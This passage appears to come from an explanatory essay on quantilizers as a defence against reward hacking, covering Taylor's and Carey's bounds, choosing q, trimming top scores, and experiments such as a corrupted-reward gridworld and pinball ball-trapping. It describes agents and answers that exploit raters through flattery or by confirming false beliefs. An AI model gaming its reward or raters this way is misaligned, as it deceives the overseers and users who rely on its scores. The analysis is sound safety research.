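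The formula still applies to quantilizers, and it shows how accurate the ratings have to be. If ratings follow a bell curve, a 0.1-quantilizer has R of about 1.75 and χ² of 9, so it is guaranteed to beat the base policy only when the correlation is above about 0.81. A 0.5-quantilizer needs a correlation above about 0.60. Correlations this high are hard to achieve when people judge difficult work.

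The guarantee's figures are also worst-case: Taylor's adversary concentrates all the error on the answer where it does the most harm. Real raters' usual mistakes, such as favouring long or flattering answers, affect a great many answers a little, so a policy with a poor guarantee might still do well with them. The worst-case assumption is easier to justify for strong selection, which favours overrated answers much as if an adversary had placed the errors on the answers it selects.

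### Carey's three cases

Carey makes a weaker assumption than Taylor. He requires only that raters overrate the base policy's answers by at most k on average, with underrated answers offsetting overrated ones. The right choice for a developer depends on how large the overrating and underrating can be.

**Only underrating is limited.** Suppose raters judge programs by running a few tests. A correct program passes all of them, so nobody underrates it. A faulty program may also pass, then do damage that could be enormous. Taylor's original cost result covers this case, and the quantilizer's guaranteed value is again its average rating minus k/q.

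Carey extends the result to raters who can underrate an answer by up to c points. Since no answer is underrated by more than c, the quantity "rating error plus c" is never negative, so it can play the part of a harm. Its average under the base policy is at most k + c, and therefore at most (k + c)/q under the quantilizer. Subtracting c again gives a guaranteed true value of

(average rating under Q) − k/q − c(1 − q)/q

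Some quantilizer still has the best guarantee, but it may not be a useful one. With q = 0.1, the last term is 9c. In the example with ratings of 5, 8 and 10, allowing raters to underrate answers by one point lowers the 0.1-quantilizer's guarantee from 7.82 to −1.18. The base policy's guarantee is still 5.28, because the errors offset each other over its own mixture of answers. Imitation therefore has a better guarantee than the 0.1-quantilizer once raters can underrate answers by more than about 0.28 points. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because imitation is a quantilizer with q = 1.

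**Overrating can be limited even when underrating is not.** Suppose a panel picks ideas for short pilot studies. An overrated idea wastes at most a week, but an idea the panel dismisses might be worth almost any amount. A maximizer is then guaranteed at least the highest rating minus c, where c is now the most by which an answer can be overrated. Imitation is guaranteed at least the base policy's average rating minus k.

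In the worst case, a quantilizer does worse than a maximizer. An adversary can overrate every idea the quantilizer might pick by the full c, and still keep the average error within k by hugely underrating one of the ideas it discards. The quantilizer then loses as much to overrating as the maximizer does, and its picks have a lower average rating.

In the running example, the maximizer's guarantee is better than imitation's if overrating can't exceed about 4.7 points, and otherwise imitation's is better. Carey's proof shows that no strategy can have a guarantee above the better of the two, which is enough to support his advice. He words the theorem as if no strategy could exceed either guarantee, but that can't be right, since the two usually differ and a strategy achieves the higher one.

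Quantilization is a bad choice in this case because raters may greatly underrate answers. A bounded rating scale alone would not make it a bad choice. Suppose true values and ratings both run from 0 to 10, and raters never underrate anything. Raters can overrate an answer by at most 10 points, but no underrated answer offsets this. The 0.1-quantilizer still loses at most 0.2 points, so its guarantee is 7.82, compared with 5.28 for imitation and 0 for the maximizer.

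Carey's condition gives a guarantee only for imitation. Suppose the base policy agrees with a user's mistaken belief half the time and corrects it half the time. Raters overrate every agreeing answer by x points and underrate every correction by x points, so their errors average zero. If the agreeing answers have the higher ratings, a 0.5-quantilizer always agrees, and raters overrate all of its answers by x points. Carey's condition holds for any x, even with k = 0, so it puts no limit on the quantilizer's loss.

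The same thing can happen to any policy that differs from the base policy. Such a policy gives some answer more often than the base policy does and another less often. An adversary can overrate the first answer and underrate the second so that the errors cancel under the base policy but not under the new one.

### Absolute and signed error

Taylor's result doesn't conflict with Carey's third case, although neither limits individual errors, because Taylor limits the average of the absolute error. In the example above, the signed error averages zero but the absolute error averages x. Under her assumption x can't be more than k, and the 0.5-quantilizer's loss is well within its limit of 2k.

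Absolute error is never negative, so it counts as a harm in the sense of the first proof, and her guarantee needs no separate limit on overrating or underrating. If the average absolute error is at most k under the base policy, the cap keeps it to at most k/q under the quantilizer. The quantilizer's average true value is therefore at most k/q below its average rating. An individual answer may still be overrated by a huge amount, but only if the base policy rarely gives it.

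A developer checking the ratings therefore has to compare experts' grades with the raters' grades answer by answer, on a sample of the base policy's answers. Even if the two average grades match exactly, that shows only that the signed error is near zero, which is compatible with the agreeing and correcting answers above.

Absolute error has its own drawback, because it counts harmless noise as well as bias. If a rating is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of one point, the average absolute error is about 0.8 points, and the guarantee for q = 0.1 subtracts 8 points. Counting only overrating, and treating underrated answers as having no error, halves this to 4 points. The proof still works, since underrating never lowers the true value below the rating, but subtracting 4 points would leave little of a ten-point scale. Such noise would do far less damage in practice than systematic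 mistakes of the same size, but both give the same average error.

### What a developer has to defend

A developer first needs a base policy with a known, low rate of harm. Showing that the rate is low takes a lot of checking. If inspectors examine 3,000 random answers from the base policy and find no exploits, the developer can be about 95% confident that its rate is below 1 in 1,000, and so that a 0.1-quantilizer's rate is below 1 in 100. The inspectors also have to be better than the ordinary raters at spotting exploits, or they will miss the same ones.

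The rate also has to be low on the questions that matter. A base policy that averages 1 exploit in 1,000 answers might almost never exploit raters on most questions but do so 10% of the time on one question in a hundred. A 0.1-quantilizer would still average at most 1% exploits, but on those questions all of its answers could be exploits.

The harm rate k in k/q has to include all of the base policy's harm, without subtracting its benefits. MIRI reports that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Suppose a base policy's financial advice ruins some clients and makes others rich, doing slightly more good than harm on average. A quantilizer might make the ruinous advice ten times as common and stop giving the good advice altogether.

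The developer also has to keep the ratings from changing the base policy. Suppose a company has freelance writers draft its answers, measures how often the drafts mislead raters, and then quantilizes over them. If it pays a bonus for each draft in the top tenth, the writers will start writing to get high ratings. The cap still holds, but it now depends on the ε of the new drafts, and the company measured ε on the old ones. The same problem arises if a developer trains the base model on the ratings and keeps using the earlier measurement.

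Finally, the guarantee covers only one choice at a time. If a system makes two independent choices with a 0.1-quantilizer, each can be up to ten times as likely as under the base distribution, so a particular pair can be up to a hundred times as likely. This matters when two steps are harmless separately but harmful together. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, extends quantilization to sequences of decisions, but it generalizes a version for repeated games that assumes the costs of separate choices are independent.

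## What quantilizing costs in performance

A quantilizer gives up some of the improvement that ratings could bring. If the ratings are accurate, a random pick from the top tenth of answers is worse than the best answer, and the protection is unnecessary. The loss depends on how much the ratings of the base policy's answers vary and how often the policy produces a good answer.

### Ratings against possible harm

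A bell curve is a convenient model for the ratings of the base policy's answers, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average rating of the top fraction q is then φ(M)/q, where M is the threshold rating and φ(M) = e^(−M²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the curve at M. The probability cap lets harm grow by a factor of up to 1/q.

| q | Threshold M | Average rating of choices | Limit on harm, relative to base policy |
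|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.80 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.28 | 1.75 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 2.33 | 2.67 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 3.09 | 3.37 | 1,000 |

Cutting q from 1 to 0.1 adds 1.75 standard deviations to the average rating. The next two tenfold cuts add 0.91 and 0.70, but each multiplies the limit on harm by ten. Strong selection is therefore a poor tradeoff unless harm is extremely rare to begin with.

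If a model's answers earn an average of 60 marks out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10, a 0.1-quantilizer averages about 77.5 marks. A maximizer that keeps the best of 1,000 answers averages about 92. The quantilizer scores about 15 marks lower, even if it chooses from the same 1,000 answers.

Some of those marks would not reflect true value, because the highest-rated answers got their ratings partly by luck. If ratings and true value follow a two-dimensional bell curve with a correlation of 0.5, each standard deviation of rating adds, on average, half a standard deviation of true value. The quantilizer then gains about 0.88 standard deviations of true value and the maximizer about 1.62, so the maximizer is still the better choice in this case. Quantilizing is better only when some top-rated answers are much worse than the overall correlation suggests.

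### Choosing q

Taylor's guarantee of A − k/q expresses the gain and the danger in the same units. A is the average rating of the quantilizer's choices, and k is the average amount by which the base policy's answers are overrated, counting underrated answers as zero.

The best q follows from writing this guarantee as (qA − k)/q, which is a total divided by the size of the group and so behaves like an average. Enlarging the group slightly brings in answers rated M. They raise the guarantee if M is above it and lower it if M is below it. The guarantee is therefore highest when the two are equal:

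M = A − k/q, or equivalently A − M = k/q

The developer should stop shrinking the group when the average of the ratings above the threshold exceeds the threshold by k/q. The guaranteed true value is then M.

If k is 0.01 standard deviations, that could mean that raters overrate one answer in 100 by a full standard deviation, or one in 1,000 by ten. With bell-curve ratings, the guarantee is 1.65 at q = 0.1, peaks at 1.94 when q is about 0.026, and falls back to 1.67 at q = 0.01. A developer who misses the best q by a factor of two or three therefore loses little, but one who goes far below it loses all the benefit of using the ratings. At q = 0.001, the guarantee is −6.63, far worse than the −0.01 guaranteed by imitating the base policy.

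The best q depends heavily on k:

| Average overrating k | Best q | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0033 | 2.72 |
| 0.01 | 0.026 | 1.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |

A developer with N rated answers to a question can apply the rule without assuming a bell curve. For each m, the developer adds up the m highest ratings, subtracts kN, and divides by m. The group size is the m with the highest result.

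Developers rarely know k, and underestimating it is worse than overestimating it. If the real k is 0.01, a developer who believes it is 0.1 will choose q = 0.18 and get a guarantee of 1.39, which is 0.55 below the best available. A developer who believes it is 0.001 will choose q = 0.0033 and get a guarantee of about zero. A larger q is therefore safer when k is uncertain.

Checking a sample tends to underestimate k, which is the dangerous mistake. If all the overrating comes from one answer in 1,000, a random check of 500 answers has a 61% chance of missing it. The developer would then estimate k as zero, and the rule would give the smallest possible q.

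A developer who cares mainly about exploits can set q from two rates, without using k. If the base policy exploits raters in at most a fraction ε of its answers and the developer will tolerate a fraction τ, q should be at least ε/τ. This calculation doesn't show whether the improvement in ratings justifies quantilizing, and it requires a reliable upper limit on the base policy's exploit rate.

Carey's forum post *When to use quantilization* (2019) argues that shrinking q towards zero is never best when k is positive, unless the ratings are so unevenly spread that their average is infinite. Imitation, or q = 1, is best when no reasonably common group of actions is much better than the average. By the rule above, imitation has the best guarantee when k is at least the gap between the base policy's average rating and its lowest rating. In the earlier example, where 90% of answers got a 5, 9.9%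 an 8 and 0.1% a 10, that gap was 0.30 points. If raters overrated the answers by more than that on average, the developer would do better not to select at all.

Strong selection raises ratings much more than it does under a bell curve if one answer in 100 earns a rating above 10, one in 10,000 earns a rating above 100, and so on. With k = 0.01 on the same scale, the best q is then 0.0001. Strong selection raises ratings less when they have an upper limit. If 30% of answers get full marks, lowering q below 0.3 can't raise the average rating any further.

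### A few bits of choice

In 2021, a critic on the LessWrong forum argued that a q-quantilizer is nearly the same as a maximizer that must describe its choice in only about log₂(1/q) bits, where a bit is one yes-or-no choice. That is 3.3 bits for a 0.1-quantilizer, 6.6 for a 0.01-quantilizer and just under 10 for a 0.001-quantilizer.

Let q be 2^(−n), so that the restricted maximizer's limit is n bits, and assume the base policy picks strategies the way one might pick random computer programs. Any strategy that takes n bits to describe then has a probability of roughly 2^(−n) or more. The best such strategy is common enough to fill the quantilizer's whole group, unless higher-rated strategies take its place. The quantilizer therefore does at least about as well as the restricted maximizer.

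The other direction uses a fixed, long, numbered list of strategies drawn from the base policy. About one in every 2^n of them is in the quantilizer's top group, so the first such strategy on the list will usually have a number not much larger than 2^n, which takes about n bits to write down. The restricted maximizer can therefore specify a strategy that reaches the quantilizer's threshold, and it will choose that one or something better. Both halves of the argument hold only up to a fixed number of extra bits, which are needed to describe the list and the instruction to use it.

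The critic concluded that quantilizers are a failure. MIRI's researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs but, according to the critic, were not satisfied with that approach. If quantilizing amounts to the same restriction, it should fail for the same reasons.

The best reply, from the comments, is that a quantilizer's performance depends on its base policy. Almost all random motor commands would fail to make a robot produce coffee, so a quantilizer over them needs an extremely small q to produce any. But if the base policy is people steering the robot with a joystick, and they succeed about half the time, a 0.25-quantilizer over their attempts will do better than they do. This quantilizer can also be described as a human imitator guided by a maximizer limited to two bits.

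This reply seems right to me as a matter of safety.

The equivalence holds, but two bits cannot specify a dangerous plan unless the base policy was already fairly likely to follow one. The argument does show that quantilizing limits performance, because selection adds only a few bits to what the base policy can already do, and any further ability has to come from the base policy.

Adam Jermyn makes a related complaint in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model underneath it to the extent that it is more powerful, and that it needs a lot of computing for the advantage it brings. A quantilizer that draws 1,000 answers and returns one costs about 1,000 times as much to run as the base policy, not including the cost of the ratings.

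One commenter in the discussion replied that he had picked the wrong comparison. A quantilizer is meant to be safer than a system trained to maximize a score, on tasks where mild selection is enough, and it doesn't have to be safer than its own base policy. The commenter also suggested training a second model on the selected answers, so that the extra computation is done only once. Each answer would then take little compute again, although the second model may not stay within the cap.

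### When good answers are rarer than exploits

The limit on selection matters most for hard tasks. Suppose a share g of the base policy's answers solve the task, a share ε are exploits that raters rate at least as highly as real solutions, and the rest fail and get low ratings.

The quantilizer is most likely to return a real solution when q = g + ε, because its group then contains every solution and every exploit but no failures. A larger q adds failures. A smaller q cannot improve the mixture, and if the exploits have the higher ratings, it removes real solutions first. The best achievable chance of a real solution is therefore

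g/(g + ε)

If the base policy solves a task 20% of the time and exploits the raters 0.1% of the time, a quantilizer with the right q raises the success rate to 99.5% and the exploit rate to only 0.5%. If the base policy solves a harder task once in 10,000 attempts and exploits the raters once in 1,000, no choice of q can raise the success rate above about 9%, because exploits outnumber solutions ten to one and the ratings don't distinguish between them. On an impossible task, every highly rated answer is an exploit.

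A developer facing such a task has to change g or ε, because searching harder with the same policy and raters does not help. A more capable base policy raises g, and raters with better tools may recognize some exploits and rate them lower.

With language models, it is easy to overlook how strong the selection is. In a forum post, Carey points out that a text generator such as GPT-3 can be modelled as a quantilizer over human writing, with q equal to the probability that a human would have written the prompt, which is usually tiny. If people would write a given prompt once in a billion texts, the cap allows a harmful text to become up to a billion times as likely as it is in human writing, so the cap gives little protection. The developer can avoid this by treating the prompted model as the base policy, but then has to measure its exploits directly and cannot assume that they are as rare as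 in human writing.

*When to use quantilization* describes a suitable task. Doing somewhat better than a human demonstrator has to be enough. The designers must have put everything important into either the explicit reward or the demonstrations, and the system must not make large, unnoticed benefits rarer. The reward also has to rise steeply enough to justify departing from imitation. In 2019, Carey thought it was an open question whether any important task met these conditions.

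MIRI also accepts that avoiding extreme strategies reduces the benefits of a very capable system along with its risks. To address this, Taylor proposes "targeted-impact" quantilization, which would limit the system's impact only within a chosen domain and allow large effects elsewhere. Its usefulness depends on identifying in advance where the harm would occur.

### A grid with one false reward

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues tested a form of quantilization on a small artificial problem. They studied agents learning from rewards that may be wrong in some situations because of a software bug, a faulty sensor or a deceived supervisor.

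Their quantilizing agent explores until it has visited every state of its environment. It then picks a random state from those whose observed reward is at least δ, goes to it and stays there. Because δ is a fixed reward level, the agent resembles the satisficer described earlier and fails in the same way if only corrupt states have an observed reward of at least δ.

Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that good states are plentiful. All rewards lie between 0 and 1, and for every δ, at least a fraction 1 − δ of states have a true reward of δ or more. If at most a fraction c of states are corrupt, the agent picks a corrupt one with probability at most c/(1 − δ). Its average true reward is then at least

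δ × (1 − c/(1 − δ))

The guaranteed reward is highest at δ = 1 − √c, where it equals (1 − √c)². If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, the agent is guaranteed about 0.94 out of a possible 1. Under the same assumptions, an ordinary reward-maximizing agent can end up with almost nothing. An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one can do just as badly, because it cannot tell which states are corrupt.

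The experiment used a grid of 25 tiles. One tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles were worth 0.1. The researchers compared the quantilizing agent with two versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each move. The ordinary version took the move with the highest estimate 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. The "softmax" version chose every move at random, but with higher probability for moves with higher estimates. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps. Each cell in the table gives the average observed reward followed by the average true reward, with the standard deviation of true reward between runs in brackets.

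| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.92 / 0.01 | 0.92 / 0.03 | 0.92 / 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.67 / 0.03 | 0.67 / 0.07 | 0.66 / 0.11 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.84 / 0.38 (0.35) | 0.93 / 0.59 (0.43) | 0.92 / 0.74 (0.35) |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.94 / 0.13 (0.27) | 0.93 / 0.62 (0.42) | 0.93 / 0.67 (0.39) |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.98 / 0.05 (0.18) | 0.94 / 0.50 (0.45) | 0.92 / 0.77 (0.32) |

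Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile, and adding goal tiles did not help it. With two or four goal tiles, the quantilizing agent got about the same observed reward as Q-learning but far more true reward.

The variation between runs is large because the agent chooses one tile and stays there. A run that settles on a goal tile earns about 0.9, and one that settles on the corrupt tile earns about zero. A quantilizer that made a new choice for each answer would spread its failures across all its users, instead of giving some of them a system that always fails.

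The sensitivity to δ is harder to explain. All three thresholds lie between the 0.1 of an empty tile and the 0.9 of a goal tile, so they select the same tiles and the agent as defined should do equally well with each. Its average true reward should be about 0.45 with one goal tile, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. The results for two and four goal tiles are reasonably close to these values. With one goal tile, the averages of 0.13 and 0.05 at the higher thresholds are much too low to be due to chance. The agent in the experiment probably differed from the definition, perhaps in how it explored or estimated rewards. Everitt and colleagues note that the best threshold changed with the number of goal tiles but do not say why.

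In one example of why ordinary randomness fails, a single action leads to an honest state with a reward just below 1, and many other actions lead to a corrupt state that shows a reward of 1. An agent that randomizes over actions, such as a softmax agent, almost always reaches the corrupt state. The quantilizing agent randomizes over the two states instead, so it picks the honest one half the time. Its advantage comes from counting the corrupt state only once, and a quantilizer whose base policy chose uniformly among actions would do no better than the softmax agent.

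The same problem appears when an agent has to keep moving to earn its reward. Many routes may pass through the same corrupt state, so sampling among highly rewarded routes gives little protection. Everitt and colleagues define a more general agent that samples among routes that earn their rewards in different places, but they say it would need too much data and computing to be practical.

They also estimate how much score a quantilizer would give up in a real game. An agent trained on a boat race learned to score points by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, without finishing the race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so a quantilizer would need to give up only about 20% of the score to have many winning strategies to choose from. An agent that had found a way to set its own reward to the maximum might have to give up much more observed reward, though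 its true reward could still rise.

In their account, quantilizing is a fallback for agents that have only the reward signal. An agent that can also learn a state's reward from other places may be able to identify the corrupt signals. A majority vote is always right when the number of viewpoints is more than twice the number that could be corrupt, and an agent that learns the true rewards this way can maximize them without losing performance. Like pooling human judgements, though, a majority vote doesn't help against a bias that most of the viewpoints share.

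### Three control tasks with human players

Carey ran larger experiments in 2019 with human play as the base policy. In each of his three tasks, the explicit reward given to the system differed from the performance he wanted. He compared quantilizers with pure imitation and with a reinforcement learning agent trained to maximize the explicit reward.

| Task | Human demonstrations | Explicit reward | True performance | What the maximizer did |
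|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive out of a valley | 901 | Distance to the right at each step | Finishing quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper: move a one-legged robot | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

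Carey recorded the Mountain Car games himself, and he and a student volunteer played Hopper for about four hours. The pinball games came from an existing collection of human play. Carey trained the imitator on all the recorded games and each quantilizer on only the top fraction of them.

The quantilizers beat the maximizers in all three tasks. The maximizers earned high explicit rewards but performed badly by the true measure, as the table suggests. Carey had no theoretical guarantee that the quantilizers would win in every task.

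The results were much weaker against imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than the imitator, while those with larger q did about as well as it did. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is true of the maximizers but not of imitation. Imitation is also the more important comparison for anyone weighing the drawbacks of quantilizing, since it takes fewer resources and has a cap of 1.

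Quantilizing probably went well in Hopper because the human demonstrations with the most forward lean were also better by the true measure, so copying them helped. In Mountain Car, by contrast, a player could earn more explicit reward by lingering on the right than by finishing. Selection can improve on the base policy only if higher explicit reward goes with better behaviour among the things people actually do.

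The pinball result is more surprising, because pinball was the only one of the three tasks for which the theory offered a guarantee. In that task, the score could overstate true performance but not understate it. Carey also found no clear relation between q and the explicit reward in pinball, although the reward rose as q fell in the other two tasks. This suggests that the trained networks did not closely approximate quantilizers.

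A shortage of data may be part of the reason. Keeping the top 1% leaves about 38 games in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. Four games are very little data for training a network to play pinball from the screen, and they may not represent the top 1% of human play well. A developer who quantilizes by training on selected examples faces this problem as well as the loss in ratings, and the shortage gets worse as q shrinks.

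The paper is inconsistent about which quantilizers Carey tested. Its methods section gives a range for q from 0.125 to 0.5, but the caption to the main results lists 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The only quantilizer that clearly beat imitation had q = 0.01, which is outside the range in the text. Carey ran each system with five random seeds, so small differences between systems may be due to chance.

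Both sets of experiments are old and small, and neither involved human raters. Carey's players supplied the demonstrations, but a program calculated every reward. The results therefore cannot show how common rater exploits are or how highly people would rate them.

Later experiments have mostly tested other ways of limiting selection. Laidlaw and colleagues penalized departures from a base policy in four settings, including one with RLHF, and found that a penalty based on their theory limited reward hacking better than the usual penalty. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) compare softened versions of best-of-n on language models. None of these methods is a quantilizer, and no published experiment seems to have had live human raters judge a quantilizer's answers.

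## Whether to discard the very highest scores

A standard quantilizer can still return the highest-rated answer. If the highest ratings are the least trustworthy, it seems odd to keep the answers that received them. Alex Altair raised this on the LessWrong forum in May 2023, in *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* Altair asked why a quantilizer doesn't sample between the 90th and 99th percentiles of the base policy's answers, or just take the answer at the 99th percentile.

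A commenter on *Explained Simply Quantilizers* proposed sampling between the 85th and 95th percentiles, because the best options by one measure are often not the best by a related one. The person who replied was sceptical and expected most cases to have bad actions in that band as well.

### What trimming gains and loses

A trimmed quantilizer discards the top-rated fraction r of the base policy's probability and samples from the rest of the top fraction q. It gives each answer it keeps a probability of D(a)/(q − r), where D(a) is the answer's probability under the base policy. With q = 0.1 and r = 0.002, it samples between the 90th and 99.8th percentiles, so "high but not extreme" means rated in the top 10% of the base policy's answers but not in the top 1 in 500.

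If 1 answer in 1,000 is an exploit and exploits always get the highest ratings, the discarded 0.2% contains every exploit, so trimming cuts their share of the choices from 1% to zero. For the model whose answers average 60 marks with a standard deviation of 10, trimming lowers the quantilizer's average only slightly, from 77.5 marks to about 77.2.

If the errors could be anywhere, trimming makes the guarantee worse. It lowers the average rating and spreads the discarded probability over the remaining answers, making each 10.2 times as likely as under the base policy instead of 10 times. This fits the worst-case theorem, under which no policy with the same cap has a better guarantee than an untrimmed quantilizer. The table compares the proposals when ratings follow a bell curve, with values in standard deviations. The last column assumes that raters overrate the base policy's answers by 0.01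 on average.

| Percentiles sampled | Average rating | Largest increase in probability | Exploits, if all in the top 0.1% | Exploits, if all in the sampled band | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 100 | 1.75 | 10 times | 1% | 1% | 1.65 |
| 90 to 99.8 | 1.73 | 10.2 times | 0 | 1.02% | 1.62 |
| 90 to 99 | 1.65 | 11.1 times | 0 | 1.11% | 1.54 |
| 85 to 95 | 1.30 | 10 times | 0 | 1% | 1.20 |

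Trimming the top 0.2% lowers the guarantee by only 0.03. If each exploit is overrated by ten standard deviations, trimming gains about 0.07 when the exploits are at the very top and loses about 0.03 when they are elsewhere in the top tenth. A developer should therefore trim if they think there is more than about a 30% chance that the exploits are at the very top. If exploits are overrated by a hundred standard deviations, a 5% chance is enough to justify trimming. If they are overrated by one, trimming is never worthwhile, because a top answer with one standard deviation taken off is still better than most of the answers that replace it.

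AISafety.info's *Would it help to cut off the top few percent of a quantilizer's distribution?* also says that trimming would probably make a quantilizer-like system safer, but that proving this would take many extra assumptions about the utility function or the distribution of actions. The most important assumption is about where the errors are.

Taking the single answer at the 99th percentile relies on the same assumption and is much riskier. Suppose a system draws 1,000 answers and always returns the tenth best. If the exploits fill the top 0.1% of ratings, the system returns one only when the draw contains at least ten, which has a chance of about one in ten million. But the rule makes answers near the 99th percentile about 130 times as likely as under the base policy, so if the exploits fill an equally wide slice there, the system returns one about 13% of the time. A quantilizer would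 return an exploit 1% of the time in both cases.

Trimming also needs large samples and finely graded ratings. With 5,000 answers, the system can discard the best 10 (0.2%) and choose among the next 490. If exploits always score highest, this reduces them to about 1 choice in 22,000. With 500 answers, it can discard only one, and exploits still make up about 1 choice in 500. With 100 answers, it can't discard 0.2%, because that is less than one answer. If 60% of answers get the same thumbs-up, the ratings can't identify the top 0.2%.

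### When high scores are good, bad or mixed

A post on the Alignment Forum describes several ways an action's score can relate to the harm it does. In the most favourable one, most actions are mediocre and harmless, fewer are good and harmless, and a very small number have the highest scores and do great harm. A quantilizer works well here if the group it samples from consists mainly of good, harmless actions, and discarding the very highest scores would remove the few harmful actions from that group.

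The same pattern can defeat a quantilizer with the wrong q, because the group it draws from is mostly mediocre if too large and entirely harmful if too small. Trimming could help when the group is too small, but only if the developer also enlarged it. A 0.001-quantilizer draws from the top 0.1%, so if that whole group consists of exploits, discarding the top 0.2% would leave nothing to draw from.

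In the worst case, the only way to get a high score is to do harm. For example, some users might give high ratings only to answers that confirm a false belief. Moving from the 99th percentile to the 90th would then reduce the harm only by reducing the score. The post concludes that such a score is a terrible choice, and that no percentile range can fix it.

The post also proposes choosing among all actions whose scores are within some percentage of the best score. "High but not extreme" would then mean close to the maximum, however rare such actions are. This avoids filling the group with mediocre actions but is more likely to leave only harmful ones. If honest answers score at most 90 and exploits score 100, a rule that accepts anything within 5% of the best score will return an exploit every time it finds one. The post suggests that this version would work best when designers cap the score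 and ensure that a safe plan can reach the cap, such as making one paperclip with suitable tools nearby.

Random error can also make the top scores less useful. Fischer, benjaminko and colleagues (2023), in *AISC team report*, calculated the average true value of actions at each score under various assumptions about error. When both error and true value followed bell curves, a higher score always meant a higher expected value, but not when extreme errors were more common than extreme true values. In one example, where some scores were much noisier than others, the actions with the highest scores were on average no better than a random action.

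That is only a mild reason to avoid the highest scores, since an answer no better than random is far from disastrous. Exploits, whether deliberate or accidental, can be much worse than a random answer, because the feature that fools the rater may itself be harmful.

The same team found that errors from several sources, each with a different average size, could make expected value rise and fall repeatedly as the score increased, so some intermediate scores can also have low expected value. For example, if raters gave one extra point for flattery and three for invented evidence, the two kinds of exploit would cluster at different ratings, and discarding the highest scores would remove at most one cluster.

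*Damages from misaligned optimization*, a post about two simulated models, shows that whether to discard the highest scores can depend on how large the estimation errors are. In one model, an agent divides a household's budget among several goods using imperfect estimates of how much the household values each. When the estimates were typically off by a factor of about three, plans that scored higher were better on average, all the way to the top. When they were off by a factor of about twenty, true quality rose until about the 95th percentile and then dropped sharply, so always choosing the plan at the 95th percentile was better than always choosing the top one.

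The other model is closer to training on human judgements. A simulated person ranks 20 example states of the world with some error, and the agent infers a utility function from the ranking. In about a quarter of 100 simulations, the state the agent rated highest was among the worst fifth of 1,000 test states. That is not reliably different from the fifth expected by chance, although the post calls it worse than random. In about another quarter, it was among the best tenth, which is much better than random. Neither model used real raters, so their turning points don't show where human ratings become unreliable.

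### Two answers, and Gillen's soft optimization

The first answer to Altair's question is that the best policy depends on how the closeness of ratings to true value is measured. A quantilizer is best when all we know is that the two are close on average over the base policy's answers. If the ratings are assumed to become less accurate more quickly, it can be best to discard the highest scores. Jeremy Gillen almost certainly wrote this answer, since its author mentions having drawn quantilizers with the top cut off and having a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme. Both details fit Gillen, who co-wrote the *AISC team report*.

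The drawings are in Gillen (2023), *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*. Soft optimization means deliberately limiting how hard a system pushes for a high score. Gillen sets the limit from a measurement of how well the system knows what people want, in four steps:

1. The system learns a range of possible true values for each course of action, with a probability for each value. It could learn this from examples that people have labelled as good or bad.
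2. The designers test these probabilities on labelled examples they kept out of training. The system gets a large penalty if it gave the correct value a low probability. The average penalty on the test yields an upper limit on the average penalty over ordinary behaviour.
3. The designers shift the penalties so that none is negative. The penalty then counts as a harm, so the probability cap limits its average in the usual way.
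4. The system considers every set of true values compatible with this limit and chooses the policy that does best in the worst of them.

The best policy is often a quantilizer, with q determined by the measured error. But it leaves out the top actions if their estimated values are too uncertain, because an adversary can overrate those actions by more for the same penalty. If a bell-curve estimate has a standard deviation of σ, overestimating the true value by x points adds x²/(2σ²) to the penalty. A five-point overestimate where σ is 5 therefore adds the same penalty as a one-point overestimate where σ is 1.

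This is a better reason to trim than a general suspicion of high scores, because it identifies which answers to remove. A high-scoring answer can stay if its score is reliable. But Gillen demonstrated the idea only in small artificial examples, with an invented limit on the error.

With human raters, the second step is difficult because labels from the same raters contain the same mistakes, so the test cannot reveal them. One of the main problems Gillen lists with the approach is that its training data is limited to outcomes people can evaluate. The method could still protect against the reward model's own mistakes, which tend to come with uncertainty that a test can detect.

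A commenter on Gillen's post objected that nearly every way of restraining a policy is the best solution to some worst-case problem. A proof that trimming is optimal is therefore a weak argument for it unless the errors it assumes resemble the real ones. Another commenter worried that developers would always be tempted to optimize slightly harder than the method allowed. Gillen hoped that a limit calculated from measured error would be less tempting to change than one picked by hand.

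The second answer to Altair separates tasks by how unusual the goal is. Trimming is fine if most of the danger comes from rare actions with extreme scores and an action at the 99th percentile is good enough, as it would be for stacking blocks. It doesn't help a system that has to do something ordinary people almost never do, such as curing cancer, because a rule that allows only likely actions will exclude the unlikely one the system needs.

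Trimming makes this limitation worse. If the base policy solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts and raters recognize the solutions as the best answers, they make up the top 0.01% of answers. A standard 0.001-quantilizer would return a solution 10% of the time. If the top 0.2% were discarded first, no quantilizer would return one. A developer who trims has to be confident that the rarest high-scoring answers are more often exploits than real solutions.

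### Aiming at a level instead of a top fraction

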